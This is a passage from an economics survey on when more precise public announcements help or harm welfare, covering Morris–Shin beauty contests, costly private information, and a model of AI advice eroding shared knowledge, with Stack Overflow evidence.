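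She expects the other shops' average increase to be 1.4 percent as well. Without a common forecast, matching costs and matching other shops require the same increase, so r no longer affects what she does. The average squared miss is 1/(α + β), or 0.8, the lowest possible with these signals.

If the bank publishes z, everyone can work out g and adjust for it exactly. They are then back in Morris and Shin's original game, where they overreact to the public signal, and the average squared miss rises to 0.84. With equal precisions and r = 0.75, welfare is −0.68 if the bank publishes and −0.50 if it acts silently. Svensson had used this as his benchmark case and shown that publishing beats doing nothing. James and Lawler instead compared publishing with silent action, which gives higher welfare.

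The bank must also offset only part of its reading. If it offset all of it, people would expect to have nothing left to adjust to and would ignore their invoices. The working-paper version, *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007), also considers a payoff under which people rely too little on public information. With this payoff, better announcements always help if the bank takes no action, but once the bank acts optimally, it again does best to announce nothing.

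James and Lawler acknowledged that other public information exists, that adjusting policy may be costly outside monetary policy, and that real policymakers have several goals. A more serious difficulty is that central banks announce their interest rates. Anyone who knows ρ and sees g can calculate z, so a visible policy reveals the information the bank was trying to withhold. Romer and Romer found that commercial forecasters revise their inflation forecasts in response to Federal Reserve policy moves. James and Lawler's result is therefore sound for a bank that can act unseen, but weak guidance for one that sets its policy in public.

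### People at the edge of a network

The harmful range also depends on who wants to match whom. In Murayama's networks, where successful matching counts toward welfare, an announcement never hurts the group if everyone's total desire to match others is equally strong. The harm he found in networks with a tight core arises when many people outside the core want to match those in it.

His simplest network has three people. Bob and Carol try to match each other and overreact to the announcement. Ann wants to be close to both Bob and the state, so she can lose more from Bob's errors than she gains from the news. Compared with no announcement, she can be worse off only if the private signals supply more than about 81 percent of the total precision, which means that α/β is below about 0.24. Morris and Shin's threshold for the same comparison can come close to 1, so the harmful range is narrower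 in this network.

Ann's loss doesn't necessarily make the group worse off, because Bob and Carol gain. The outcome depends on how many people are in Ann's position. Suppose the announcement is one-ninth as precise as a private signal, core members put a weight of 0.95 on matching the core, and people at the edge put a weight of 0.2 on matching it. Murayama's condition then implies that the group loses when there are at least nine people at the edge for each core member. With weights of 0.99 and 0.36, a ratio of two and a half to one is enough for the group to lose.

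He thinks the danger is greatest in markets where dealers trade directly with one another, because these tend to have a dense core. Production networks usually have hubs with few links between them. A regulator who knows only how strongly people, on average, want to match one another can't tell these cases apart.

### What remains to be measured

The one-eighth limit, the hurdle rate and the figures in the correlated example follow from the assumptions, so nobody disputes them. Whether a particular announcement does harm depends on r and the two precisions, which vary by subject. For inflation forecasts by a large central bank, the evidence on α is good enough to put the announcement far outside the range where a small improvement hurts. That evidence is much less informative about an official's view of the proper level of share prices, or about a topic on which individual firms know a great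 deal. Economists have mostly compared central banks with other forecasters, so they know far less about β, the precision of an individual's private information.

The coordination weight is harder still to pin down, because a central bank can change it. In his 2003 comment, Svensson considered firms that set prices partly by what other firms charge and partly by demand. If the bank aims at a mix of the price level and output, with a relative weight λ on output, the coordination weight is

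r = 1 − ξ/λ

where ξ measures how strongly a firm's price responds to demand. With ξ = 0.25, r is 0.75 when λ is 1 and falls to 0.5 when λ is 0.5. By Morris and Shin's welfare measure, a more precise announcement can no longer do harm at that point. If λ falls below 0.25, r becomes negative and firms want to differ from one another.

Svensson also doubted that firms form endless guesses about each other's guesses, and admitted that he would struggle to answer survey questions about them himself. The outcome depends heavily on what people assume when they stop guessing. If the shopkeeper stops at her own estimate of 3 percent and assumes that every further guess is the same, she raises her prices by 3 percent and does not overreact to the forecast. If she assumes that every further guess equals the published forecast of 2 percent, she settles on 2.5 percent and relies on the forecast even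 more than in the full model, where she settles on 2.56 percent. Svensson saw no clear reason to think one shortcut more plausible than the other.

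## Which payoffs make reliance on public information excessive

Svensson disagreed with Morris and Shin about precision, but they all used the same measure of welfare, in which successful matching has no value. That measure depends on a single term in the payoff. Without that term, shopkeepers would set exactly the same prices, but a better forecast would always help them.

The matching part of Morris and Shin's payoff, −r(Lᵢ − L̄), equals

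−r(aᵢ − ā)² + r × dispersion

where dispersion is the average squared distance between people's actions and the average action. The first part is what a shop loses by standing apart. The second is a reward that every shop receives when shops in general disagree. In the earlier example of three shops, the middle one loses nothing by standing apart, so its gain of 2/3 consists entirely of this reward.

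The reward does not affect anyone's decision, but when everyone's payoffs are added up, it exactly cancels the losses from standing apart. Angeletos and Pavan call it an ad hoc externality (an externality is an effect on other people that a person ignores when she decides). The reward suits a newspaper competition with a fixed prize, where one reader's mistake improves another's chances. In other settings it needs a justification. Hellwig (2005), in *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures*, shows that if the reward is removed and nothing else changes, people use their signals as well as they could under any rule that everyone followed, and more precise public or private information raises welfare.

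### Two degrees of coordination

Angeletos and Pavan's general test compares two numbers. The first is the equilibrium degree of coordination, which is how much a person changes her own action when she expects the average action to rise by one unit and her view of the state stays the same. In Morris and Shin's model, this is the coordination weight, r.

To define the other number, the socially optimal degree of coordination r*, suppose the shopkeepers could agree on a rule for turning a forecast and an invoice into a price before any of them had seen either. They cannot show each other their invoices later, but everyone follows the rule. The rule with the highest expected welfare is the efficient use of information, and r* is the coordination weight that would lead self-interested shopkeepers to follow it.

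To calculate r*, split the average squared miss into two parts. Volatility, w²/α, is the squared distance between the average action and the state, and it comes from the error in the announcement that everyone shares. Dispersion, (1 − w)²/β, comes from private errors. If a unit of volatility costs society v and a unit of dispersion costs it d, then

r* = 1 − v/d

and the best public weight is α/(α + (1 − r*)β). This is the equilibrium formula with r* in place of r, so people rely too much on the announcement when r is above r* and too little when r is below it. Leaning on a common signal reduces dispersion at the price of more volatility, which is why a high cost of dispersion raises r*.

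In Morris and Shin's model the two costs are equal, so r* is zero and any wish to match others is excessive. Angeletos and Pavan define a beauty contest by this property and the condition that people would do what is best for the group if they knew the state.

### Relying too much and being harmed by news

As in the 2002 model, people can rely too heavily on an announcement and still benefit when it becomes more precise. Angeletos and Pavan separate two effects of greater precision. Each person's estimate becomes more accurate, and people's errors become more alike. If people who knew the state would do what is best for the group, greater accuracy always helps. More similar errors can hurt when r exceeds r*, but the gain in accuracy may outweigh that harm.

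Hellwig works out when it doesn't. In terms of r and r*, a small improvement in the announcement does harm when

α/β < (1 − r)[1 − 2(1 − r)/(1 − r*)]

The right-hand side is positive only if r is greater than (1 + r*)/2. When r* is zero, this becomes Morris and Shin's requirement that r exceed one half.

A simple welfare function shows how the sign changes. Keep the average squared miss, but add a penalty for dispersion:

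W = −(average of (aᵢ − θ)²) − D × dispersion

Each unit of volatility now lowers welfare by 1 and each unit of dispersion by 1 + D, so r* = D/(1 + D). In the table, r is 0.75. If the two signals are equally precise, people give the announcement a weight of 0.80, whatever D is.

| Penalty on dispersion (D) | Socially optimal degree (r*) | Best public weight if α = β | Effect of a more precise announcement | Effect of more precise private signals |
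|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Harmful if α/β is below 0.125 | Always good |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | Harmful if α/β is below 0.063 | Always good |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Always good | Always good |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Always good | Always good |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | Always good | Harmful if α/β is above 1.25 |

When D is between 1 and 3, people still rely too much on the announcement, but every improvement in it makes them better off. When D is above 3, they rely on it too little. When D is above 7, better private information can make them worse off, because it leads them to rely even less on an announcement they already underuse.

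In Morris and Shin's case, with β = 1 and α = 1/8, publishing the poor forecast raises volatility from 0 to 0.89 and lowers dispersion from 1 to 0.44. The total loss rises from 1 to 1.33 if there is no extra penalty on dispersion (D = 0), but falls from 2 to 1.78 if D = 1.

At D = 3 the equilibrium is efficient, and people's wish to match each other makes announcements more valuable. Angeletos and Pavan show that in efficient economies, public information becomes more valuable relative to private information as r rises. With this welfare function, a small increase in α is worth 1/(1 − r) times as much as an equal increase in β, or four times as much at r = 0.75.

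### Investment that raises other people's returns

Angeletos and Pavan (2004), in *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, study investors who each earn more when others invest too. Someone who invests an amount a receives Aa − a²/2, where the return is

A = (1 − r)θ + rā

and r is below one half. Her best investment equals the return she expects, so she follows the same decision rule as the shopkeepers. She also overreacts to public news. If α is below (1 − r)β, a more precise announcement even makes total investment more volatile.

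Here, however, the socially optimal degree of coordination is 2r. Each investor considers how others' investment raises her own return but ignores how hers raises theirs, so investors coordinate too little. Volatility reduces welfare only 1 − 2r times as much as dispersion does, and a more precise announcement always raises welfare.

Angeletos and Pavan then turn this model into Morris and Shin's by adding (θ − A)ā to everyone's payoff. No investor can influence this term, so behavior stays the same. But when payoffs are summed, the term cancels everything that investors gain from each other, so matching has no value to the group.

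The contrast with the 2002 result is narrower than it first appears, because Morris and Shin's condition also rules out harm from a more precise announcement when r is below one half. The two models differ on whether people rely on the announcement too much and whether better private information can do harm. In the 2004 paper, it can if r is above one third, because better-informed investors become harder for others to predict. At r = 0.4, it does harm when the announcement is more than 1.8 times as precise as a private signal.

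That calculation leaves out another effect of the spillover. Even investors who know θ respond to it too weakly. At r = 0.25 they invest θ, although 1.5θ would be best for the group. Better information, whether public or private, strengthens investors' response. Angeletos and Pavan (2005) included this benefit in *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* and found that better private information always helps too.

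Noise in the public signal can still be useful if people might settle on a bad outcome, a possibility that Morris and Shin's model excludes. In a second model in the 2004 paper, a project costs 1 and returns θ, plus another 1 if at least half of all investors take part. If everyone knows that θ is between 0 and 1, each investor does best to invest if the others invest and to abstain if they abstain, but everyone is better off when all invest. A precise public signal makes both outcomes possible, and adding noise can rule one of them out. More noise can therefore raise welfare if investors would otherwise settle on abstaining.

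### Shops whose prices differ by mistake

Hellwig's model is closer to the shopkeeper's situation. Each firm has many rivals but sells a slightly different product, which gives it some power over its price. Economists call this monopolistic competition. Each firm sets its price before it knows how much money people will have to spend. The coordination weight r can take any value between 0 and 1, including those at which Morris and Shin found that public information can do harm.

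Let σ be the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases of one product relative to others when its relative price rises by 1 percent. In Hellwig's model σ is greater than 1, and the loss from imperfect information is proportional to

volatility + [σ/(1 − r)] × dispersion

This gives r* = 1 − (1 − r)/σ, which is always greater than r. Firms give public news more weight than its value as evidence justifies, but it would be socially optimal for them to rely on it even more.

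Price dispersion is wasteful here because it shifts production to the wrong firms. If two shops have the same costs but one underestimates them, that shop sets a lower price and draws customers from the other. It must then produce more at rising unit costs while the other has spare capacity. When firms rely more on their own invoices, they also make it harder for each other to predict the average price and the demand for their own products, and none of them takes this effect on the others into account.

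Suppose r is 0.75 and σ is 6, so that a unit of dispersion lowers welfare 24 times as much as a unit of volatility. If there was no public information before, a forecast one-eighth as precise as a private signal now cuts the loss by about half, instead of raising it by a third. The effect of private information also changes, because more accurate invoices now lower welfare until they are about 2.7 times as precise as the forecast. Hellwig finds that such a range exists whenever σ is above 2.

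He can still reproduce the 2002 result in a simplified version of his model if he judges outcomes by a standard formula that penalizes swings in inflation and output but ignores differences between firms' prices. A central bank that used such a formula could therefore judge its announcements harmful when they were helping.

### Efficient and distorted business cycles

In every case so far where better announcements helped, people who knew the state would either do what is best for the group or respond to the state too weakly. If they would respond too strongly, information can do harm even when nobody wants to match other people's actions.

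In an example from Angeletos and Pavan's 2007 paper, investors earn θ₁ + θ₂ per unit invested, but society gains only θ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.8 and θ₂ rises by 1. The best response for society is to invest 0.2 more. Investors who learn of the rise invest 1 more, so they overinvest by 0.8, while those who don't learn of it underinvest by only 0.2. Any information about θ₂, public or private, lowers welfare when λ is above one half, while information about θ₁ always raises it. Both r and r* are zero in this example, so coordination does not cause the harm.

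*Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information* (Angeletos, Iovino and La'O, 2011) applies this distinction to a model of the business cycle. Firms and workers on separate "islands" choose employment and production knowing their local conditions but not everyone else's. Some shocks change technology or preferences, and therefore how much the economy should produce. Others change markups (the margins firms can charge above cost) or the labor wedge (a gap between what work is worth and what workers receive for it). These distortions move output away from its ideal level, creating what economists call an output gap.

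When changes in technology and preferences drive the business cycle, more precise information raises welfare however strongly firms' decisions depend on one another. A more precise public signal may make output gaps more volatile, but it also reduces the dispersion of relative prices, and this benefit always outweighs any harm from the added volatility.

When markups and labor wedges drive the business cycle, better-informed firms respond more to these distortions, and both kinds of loss grow. Better information also reduces uncertainty, which raises average output toward its ideal level. It therefore lowers welfare overall only if the average distortion is not too large.

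To see which case is more likely, Angeletos and colleagues set the shocks in their model to match those that Smets and Wouters had estimated in 2007 for the US economy. Technology shocks were common enough to make the value of information positive. The mix of shocks determined the sign of this value, and the strength of firms' dependence on one another affected its size. The result therefore depends on how accurately the mix was estimated, and it also assumes that firms can adjust their prices freely.

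Angeletos and colleagues conclude that lessons drawn from beauty contests do not apply to business cycles. The argument is strong for standard business-cycle models, because firms in them depend on one another through the demand they create, which makes coordination socially valuable. Financial markets are harder to assess. Angeletos and Pavan pointed out in 2007 that nobody had yet derived Keynes's beauty contest from a proper model of how traders profit and lose. Without such a model, there is no way to calculate r* for those markets.

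### Who gains from agreement and who loses

The same test works for a new case without a full model. The test is whether people would be better off in total if they all made the same mistake instead of different ones, with their average squared miss unchanged. If they would be better off, r* is positive, and some reliance on public information beyond its value as evidence is justified. If the total would stay the same because each person's gain is someone else's loss, as in the newspaper competition, r* is zero. If they would be worse off, r* is negative.

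Total welfare has to include people outside the group whose actions are being compared. For instance, Angeletos and Pavan's competitive economy is efficient if welfare includes both buyers and producers. If it includes only the producers, as it might for a country that exports the product, they should rely even less on public information than they do, although everyone behaves the same way in both cases. Similarly, Angeletos and Pavan find that firms competing on price raise their total profits by sharing information, but total profits don't include the effect on customers.

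Outsiders can also make an announcement more harmful. For example, suppose analysts want their forecasts to be close to both the truth and one another, with the same payoffs as in Morris and Shin's model, and their clients act on the average forecast. The analysts' private errors cancel in that average, so clients suffer only from the error in the public information that all the analysts used. If this error harms the clients as much as it harms the analysts, volatility counts twice and dispersion once, which makes r* equal to −1. A more precise announcement can then do harm at any r above zero. At r = 0.5, it does harm whenever α/β is below one quarter, but it would do none if only the analysts' errors counted.

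## When people stop gathering information of their own

The discussion so far has assumed that the shopkeeper gets the information in her invoices without effort. In practice she has to call suppliers and compare quotes, and a good forecast from the central bank can lead her to gather less information, as well as to rely less on what she finds. In Morris and Shin's own model, the drop in gathering favors publishing the forecast over staying silent, because the effort people save can outweigh the harm from overreaction.

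### Paying for precision

Suppose the cost of a private signal is linear in its precision, so each unit of precision costs c and a signal of precision β costs cβ. This fits a shopkeeper who can always call one more supplier, if every call takes the same time and adds the same precision. She chooses β knowing how precise the forecast will be, then sees both signals and sets her price.

The noise in her private signal enters her price with a weight of 1 − w. It moves her away from both the state and the average price. The weights on those two errors in her payoff add up to 1, so the noise costs her (1 − w)²/β on average, and extra precision reduces that cost at the rate (1 − w)²/β². She stops gathering when this rate has fallen to c, which means that (1 − w)/β = √c. In the 2002 model (1 − w)/β equals (1 − r)/[α + (1 − r)β], so

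α + (1 − r)β = (1 − r)/√c

The right-hand side does not depend on the forecast, so each extra unit of public precision removes 1/(1 − r) units of private precision, until people gather no private information. Someone with no wish to match others (r = 0) gives up one unit of private precision for each extra unit of public precision, while someone with r = 0.75 gives up four.

The table uses r = 0.75 and c = 0.04, which are round numbers for illustration, not estimates. Net utility is the original payoff minus the cost of gathering information. The original payoff gives the average squared error a weight of 1 − r.

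| Public precision (α) | Private precision (β) | Average squared error | Loss from errors | Cost of gathering | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

As α rises from 0 to 1, the average squared error more than triples, but each shopkeeper is better off, losing 0.12 through larger errors and saving 0.16 on gathering information. If they had all kept β at 5 out of habit, the error would be only 0.26, but net utility would be about −0.265, lower than with no forecast.

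Without a public forecast, much of the shopkeepers' information gathering is wasteful, because part of what each gains by knowing more than her rivals comes at their expense. Each buys 5 units of precision, but the group would do best if everyone bought 2.5, which would give a net utility of −0.20. A public forecast reduces this competitive buying.

### Why the shape of the cost matters

Colombo and Femminis proved the general result in 2008. With linear costs, and as long as people still gather some information of their own, each unit of public precision raises welfare by exactly c, whatever r is. Publishing is therefore worthwhile if the bank can supply precision at a lower unit cost than people can acquire it. *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition* (Ui 2014) shows that more public information raises welfare for every α and every r if and only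 if the cost is linear over the relevant range. If the cost is strictly convex, so that each further unit of precision costs more than the last, a more precise announcement can again lower welfare.

Ui splits the effect of a more precise announcement in two. The direct effect is the one in the 2002 paper, with private precision held constant. The indirect effect comes from people gathering less information. In the top row of the table, where α is 0, the direct effect per unit of extra public precision is −0.08 and the indirect effect is +0.12, for a total of +0.04. When α is 1, the total is still +0.04, but the direct effect is +0.112 and the indirect effect is −0.072, because people now gather too little for the good of the group.

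The indirect effect is weaker when costs are convex, so that each extra unit of precision costs more than the last. A shopkeeper who calls both nearby and distant suppliers will drop the more expensive distant calls first. The remaining calls cost less, so she has less reason to drop them too. If r = 0.75 as before and the cost of precision is 0.0016β³/3, people still choose β = 5 without an announcement, and the last unit still costs them 0.04. But at first each unit of α removes two units of β instead of four.

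| Private precision | A small improvement does harm if α is below | The announcement is worse than silence if α is below |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, linear cost | Never | Never |
| Chosen, cubic cost | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Fixed at 5 | 0.625 | 2.5 |

More generally, if the cost is proportional to βᵏ, harm is possible only when r is above (k + 1)/(2k), which is 0.75 for a quadratic cost and 0.67 for a cubic one. As k grows, this threshold approaches Morris and Shin's limit of one half, because people then hardly change what they gather. The harm in the cubic case is also slight, with net utility falling from −0.117 to −0.119 at worst. So the 2002 result still holds when people choose how much to learn, but over a smaller range of r and, at least in this example, with much less harm.

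### When one person's effort informs another

In *Information Acquisition and Welfare* (2014), Colombo, Femminis and Pavan studied the same choice with a much wider set of payoffs. According to Ui, they found that letting people choose the precision of their private information in Morris and Shin's game never turns a helpful announcement into a harmful one. More broadly, they argue that people may use their information as well as possible and still gather the wrong amount of it.

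Suppose shopkeepers already give the forecast the weight that is best for them as a group, and every pricing error costs their customers as much as it costs the shops. Counting the customers' losses doubles the social cost of both volatility and dispersion. The ratio of these costs stays the same, so the best weight on the forecast does too. But each unit of precision is worth twice as much to society as to the shopkeeper who pays for it, so she buys too little.

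The saving in the first table is a real saving only because the shopkeeper's invoices were of no use to anyone else. If her effort also informs other people, through her prices or what she writes down, they lose something when she stops. She won't count their loss when she decides how much information to gather, but it still has to be weighed against what she saves by stopping. Rahi and Zigrand (2018), in *Information acquisition, price informativeness, and welfare*, analyzed a market in which prices pass on what traders learn. They found that when private signals are noisy, discouraging people from gathering information may benefit some of them and hurt none.

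### Shared knowledge and personal advice

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models effort that informs others. Nobody in the model wants to match anyone else, so r is zero and overreaction plays no part. The working paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer reviewed.

Each person has to estimate a common state, θ, which stands for general knowledge such as how a disease works, and a personal state, such as the condition of the patient in front of her. Her effort gives her a private signal about her personal state and adds a little to a public signal about the common state that later generations will see. She ignores her contribution to the public signal because it is too small to affect her own result. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants her own system to run again. Publishing a clear account of the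 fix would help many later programmers but bring her little benefit.

The third source of information is AI, which gives each person advice about her personal state with precision τ. In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge.

Write G(p) for the probability that an estimate of precision p falls within one unit of the truth. A person's expected payoff is

U = bG(S) + (1 − b)G(S)G(P) − eᵏ/k

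S is the precision of shared knowledge. P is the precision of what she knows about her own case, which is the sum of the precision she starts with, the precision her effort e adds, and τ. Shared knowledge alone has value b, which is at least 0 and less than 1, but knowledge of her own case is useless without shared knowledge. The exponent k is greater than 1 and sets how steeply the cost of effort rises.

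Shared knowledge encourages effort because G(S) multiplies G(P). Suppose effort would raise a doctor's chance of reading her patient correctly from 38 to 68 percent. If medical knowledge about the disease is correct 95 percent of the time, her effort raises the chance of getting both right by 29 percentage points. If it is correct only 38 percent of the time, the gain is 11 points. Personal advice discourages effort because it leaves less to gain. If a doctor's AI system already reads the patient correctly 95 percent of the time, her own work can add at most 5 points.

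In Morris and Shin's model, better public information discouraged people from gathering their own because the forecast and the invoices measured the same quantity. Here, shared knowledge and personal effort concern different quantities that people need together, so better public information encourages gathering. Advice that only one person receives crowds it out instead.

### How shared knowledge collapses

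Shared knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

Sₜ₊₁ = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(Sₜ + hNeₜ)]

where N is the number of people who pool what they learn and h is the precision that a unit of effort contributes. Effort first raises the precision of the stock. Then the world changes, as new diseases or financial products appear, and this adds Σ² to the variance. If nobody makes any effort and Σ² is 0.25, a stock with a precision of 1 drops to 0.8 after one period and 0.67 after two.

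Whether a society can recover from having almost no shared knowledge depends on k. When S is tiny, change removes about Σ²S² of it per period, so keeping it level takes effort in proportion to S². People choose effort by setting its marginal cost, eᵏ⁻¹, equal to its marginal benefit, which is proportional to √S when S is small. Their effort is therefore proportional to S raised to the power 1/[2(k − 1)]. If that power is greater than 2, effort shrinks faster than the upkeep it has to cover, and the remaining knowledge drains away. This happens when

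k − 1 < 1/4

Shared knowledge can disappear for good only if a 1 percent fall in the return to effort cuts effort by more than 4 percent. If effort responds less than that, which is the case when k − 1 is above 1/4, any remaining shared knowledge grows back.

Costs that satisfy this condition are close to linear, which was the safest case in Ui's analysis. In both models, people facing such costs cut back sharply when the return to effort falls. This mostly saves Ui's shopkeepers from a wasteful race, at least while the forecast is poor, but it means that Acemoglu and colleagues' doctors stop producing something that others relied on.

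When k − 1 is below 1/4, there is a critical level of AI accuracy. As long as accuracy is below that level, a society can settle at either a high level of shared knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. The starting amount needed to reach the high level rises as AI improves. Once accuracy passes the critical level, the society ends up with no shared knowledge, however much it had at the start. This drop is sudden because the high level is still well above zero when accuracy reaches the critical level.

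### More accurate advice and lower welfare

Welfare can fall even outside the range where collapse is self-sustaining. The next table gives the model's solution for k = 2, which is well outside that range. The other values, again only illustrative, are b = 0, hN = 1 and Σ² = 0.25. What people know about their own case beforehand has a precision of 1, and each unit of effort adds 1 to it. Welfare is the long-run payoff of a typical generation.

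| AI precision (τ) | Effort | Shared knowledge (S) | Chance of being right about the common state | Chance of being right about one's own case | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.65 | 58% | 71% | 0.403 |
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.52 | 53% | 79% | 0.414 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.42 | 48% | 85% | 0.406 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.28 | 40% | 92% | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 28% | 97% | 0.269 |

AI advice of modest precision makes people better off, but by the time its precision reaches 2, they are worse off than they were without it. They know their own cases far better but understand less of the background that gives that knowledge its value. Each generation is still right to use the advice, because given what it inherits, it is better off with AI than without, but its use of the advice harms later generations.

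Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally if people start with some minimum of knowledge about their own cases. Welfare rises with the accuracy of the advice up to a certain point, which may be zero, and then falls. As accuracy grows without limit, welfare falls to what people would have with no information. This happens because improving the advice helps less once it is already good, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm than the last.

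One of the two proposed remedies is to pool human knowledge more effectively, which in the model means a larger N. This always raises welfare, and it makes collapse less likely, but the returns diminish sharply. When N is already large, society has to square N to double the AI accuracy it can tolerate.

The other remedy is to deliberately make the advice less accurate. A regulator would first withhold personal AI advice until shared knowledge had recovered, then allow it up to the accuracy that maximizes welfare. If shared knowledge is already healthy, the first stage is unnecessary. With a very large N, the best accuracy is 1/k of the critical level at which shared knowledge collapses, so at k = 1.2 the regulator would cap accuracy at about five-sixths of that level.

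Acemoglu and colleagues also relax some of their assumptions. If AI helps people pool knowledge and also advises them, the best level of AI accuracy is still finite, as long as the pooling improves slowly enough. If AI produces a fixed amount of new general knowledge, shared knowledge can't fall to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. And if people can partly separate learning about their own case from contributing to shared knowledge, collapse requires a flatter cost than before.

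*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarizes two other 2026 models relevant to this worry. In Baumann and colleagues' model, people choose between making an effort themselves and using a generative model whose benefit declines as more people use it, and welfare can end up lower than it was before AI. Collins and colleagues start from Rogers' paradox, an older result that copying does not make a population better off in the long run, even though copying is easier than learning, because copiers depend on others to keep learning. The paradox still holds when people copy an AI system that tracks the population's average, but not if they learn for themselves after finding that the AI's answer has failed.

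### The case against the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that AI can weaken people's incentive to add to shared knowledge, but raise five objections to the model. The most important is that nobody has measured how much AI changes people's effort to learn. Doctors and lawyers keep up their training because of licensing, liability and professional pride, so their effort may hardly change, while people who learn only to get a task done may stop learning at once. The trap could therefore exist in some fields and not in others.

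This objection applies more to collapse than to welfare. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that if effort responds weakly, the best accuracy is at or near the limit of what AI can do. In the original model, a weak response rules out the trap and may raise the accuracy at which welfare starts to fall, but welfare still falls eventually, as the k = 2 example shows.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that Acemoglu and colleagues treat AI as unable to produce general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures and has added to biologists' shared knowledge. One version of the original model does include such additions, but their size doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. Kallel and El Louadi let them grow with accuracy, in which case shared knowledge may rise instead of falling. This criticism is sound. A related weakness is that people in the basic model can't get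 general knowledge from the AI. A patient doesn't need to know much medicine herself if her AI doctor can combine knowledge of her disease with information about her symptoms.

A third objection is that the model fixes the division between general and personal knowledge, so it cannot represent new skills that people develop by working with AI. The fourth objection draws on history. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, worried that writing would ruin memory, and people had similar fears about printing and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi concede that this argument is limited because earlier tools stored and spread the results of reasoning, while AI can also do the reasoning.

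The critics' last objection is to limiting accuracy as a remedy. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that limited accuracy on its own would be at a disadvantage. The critics prefer to strengthen the institutions that pool and check human knowledge, such as universities, professional bodies and open repositories. Acemoglu and colleagues' results support that preference, since better pooling helps at any level of accuracy.

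Kallel and El Louadi add a feedback effect in which AI advice becomes less reliable as shared knowledge declines. They call this the model's most distinctive prediction and propose to test it. But the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues holds the accuracy of AI constant, so finding that advice stayed reliable would not count against that model.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The best-documented case of falling contributions is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and answers that anyone can search. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared activity on Stack Overflow after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with activity on similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected. Stack Overflow's activity fell by about 25 percent within six months. According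 to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages.

Questions on Stack Overflow have since fallen much further. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which uses counts from the site's public database, users posted 1,336,266 questions in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, down from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014. ChatGPT can't account for the whole decline. Annual questions had already fallen by 39 percent between 2016 and 2022, and new users had long complained of hostile treatment by moderators.

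If AI advice is replacing public questions, the questions that AI answers best should decline first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, tested this by having an AI system grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33 percent to about 7 percent, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. The share of easy questions fell mainly on topics where Stack Overflow already had a lot of material, which AI developers had used for training.

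Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge persists while simple knowledge erodes is true only of the shares of questions. The total has shrunk so much that the number of advanced questions must have fallen too. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from roughly 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. This fall matters for the collapse model because a new and difficult question may add a good deal to shared knowledge, while a basic question answered years ago adds little.

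Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped users by what they had mostly done in the year before ChatGPT and followed them for a year afterward. Those who had mostly answered questions gave fewer answers. Those who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, but their wording became more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of their answers than before.

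Kim and colleagues report that Wikipedia page views and editing both fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT would say on the subject. Han and colleagues found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people come largely to talk to each other, so people have not simply lost interest in online communities.

All these studies count public contributions, but a programmer who works through a problem in a private chat with an AI system may think as hard as she did before. Kallel and El Louadi therefore warn that some of the knowledge may have moved into private chats instead of disappearing. The next programmer with the same problem still loses out because, as Kim and colleagues point out, other people don't check what is said in a private chat and can't search for it later.

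## When the announcer learns from the people it informs

A central bank can suffer a similar loss, because it learns how the economy is doing from the prices and plans of the people it informs. Replying to Svensson in a later paper, Morris, Shin and Tong repeated the warning that a bank which shapes beliefs too well will see only its own views in those prices and plans.

Morris and Shin make the argument at length in a 2005 paper that disputes a 2004 speech by Ben Bernanke. Bernanke had claimed that a central bank that regularly explains its views helps markets price assets more efficiently and brings traders' expectations closer to its own. Morris and Shin accept that expectations move closer, but think this is a reason to doubt that prices become more efficient. If expectations move closer because traders adopt the bank's view, prices contain less of the traders' own information.

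The loss falls on everyone who uses prices as information. Morris and Shin borrow an example from Irving Fisher, in which a landowner can use a plot for forestry, farming or strip mining. Forestry pays best when long-term interest rates are low and mining when they are high, so a misleading rate leads to the wrong choice, which may be hard to reverse. The landowner need not want to match other people. The dispute over whether people benefit from successfully matching one another therefore doesn't settle how much uninformative prices harm others.

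### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Morris and Shin had already considered an outside observer in 2002. They imagined a principal, such as a central bank, who wants the average action of n people to be as close as possible to the state and does not mind how far each person is from it. If everyone gives the announcement a weight of w, the average misses the state by an expected squared error of

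w²/α + (1 − w)²/(nβ)

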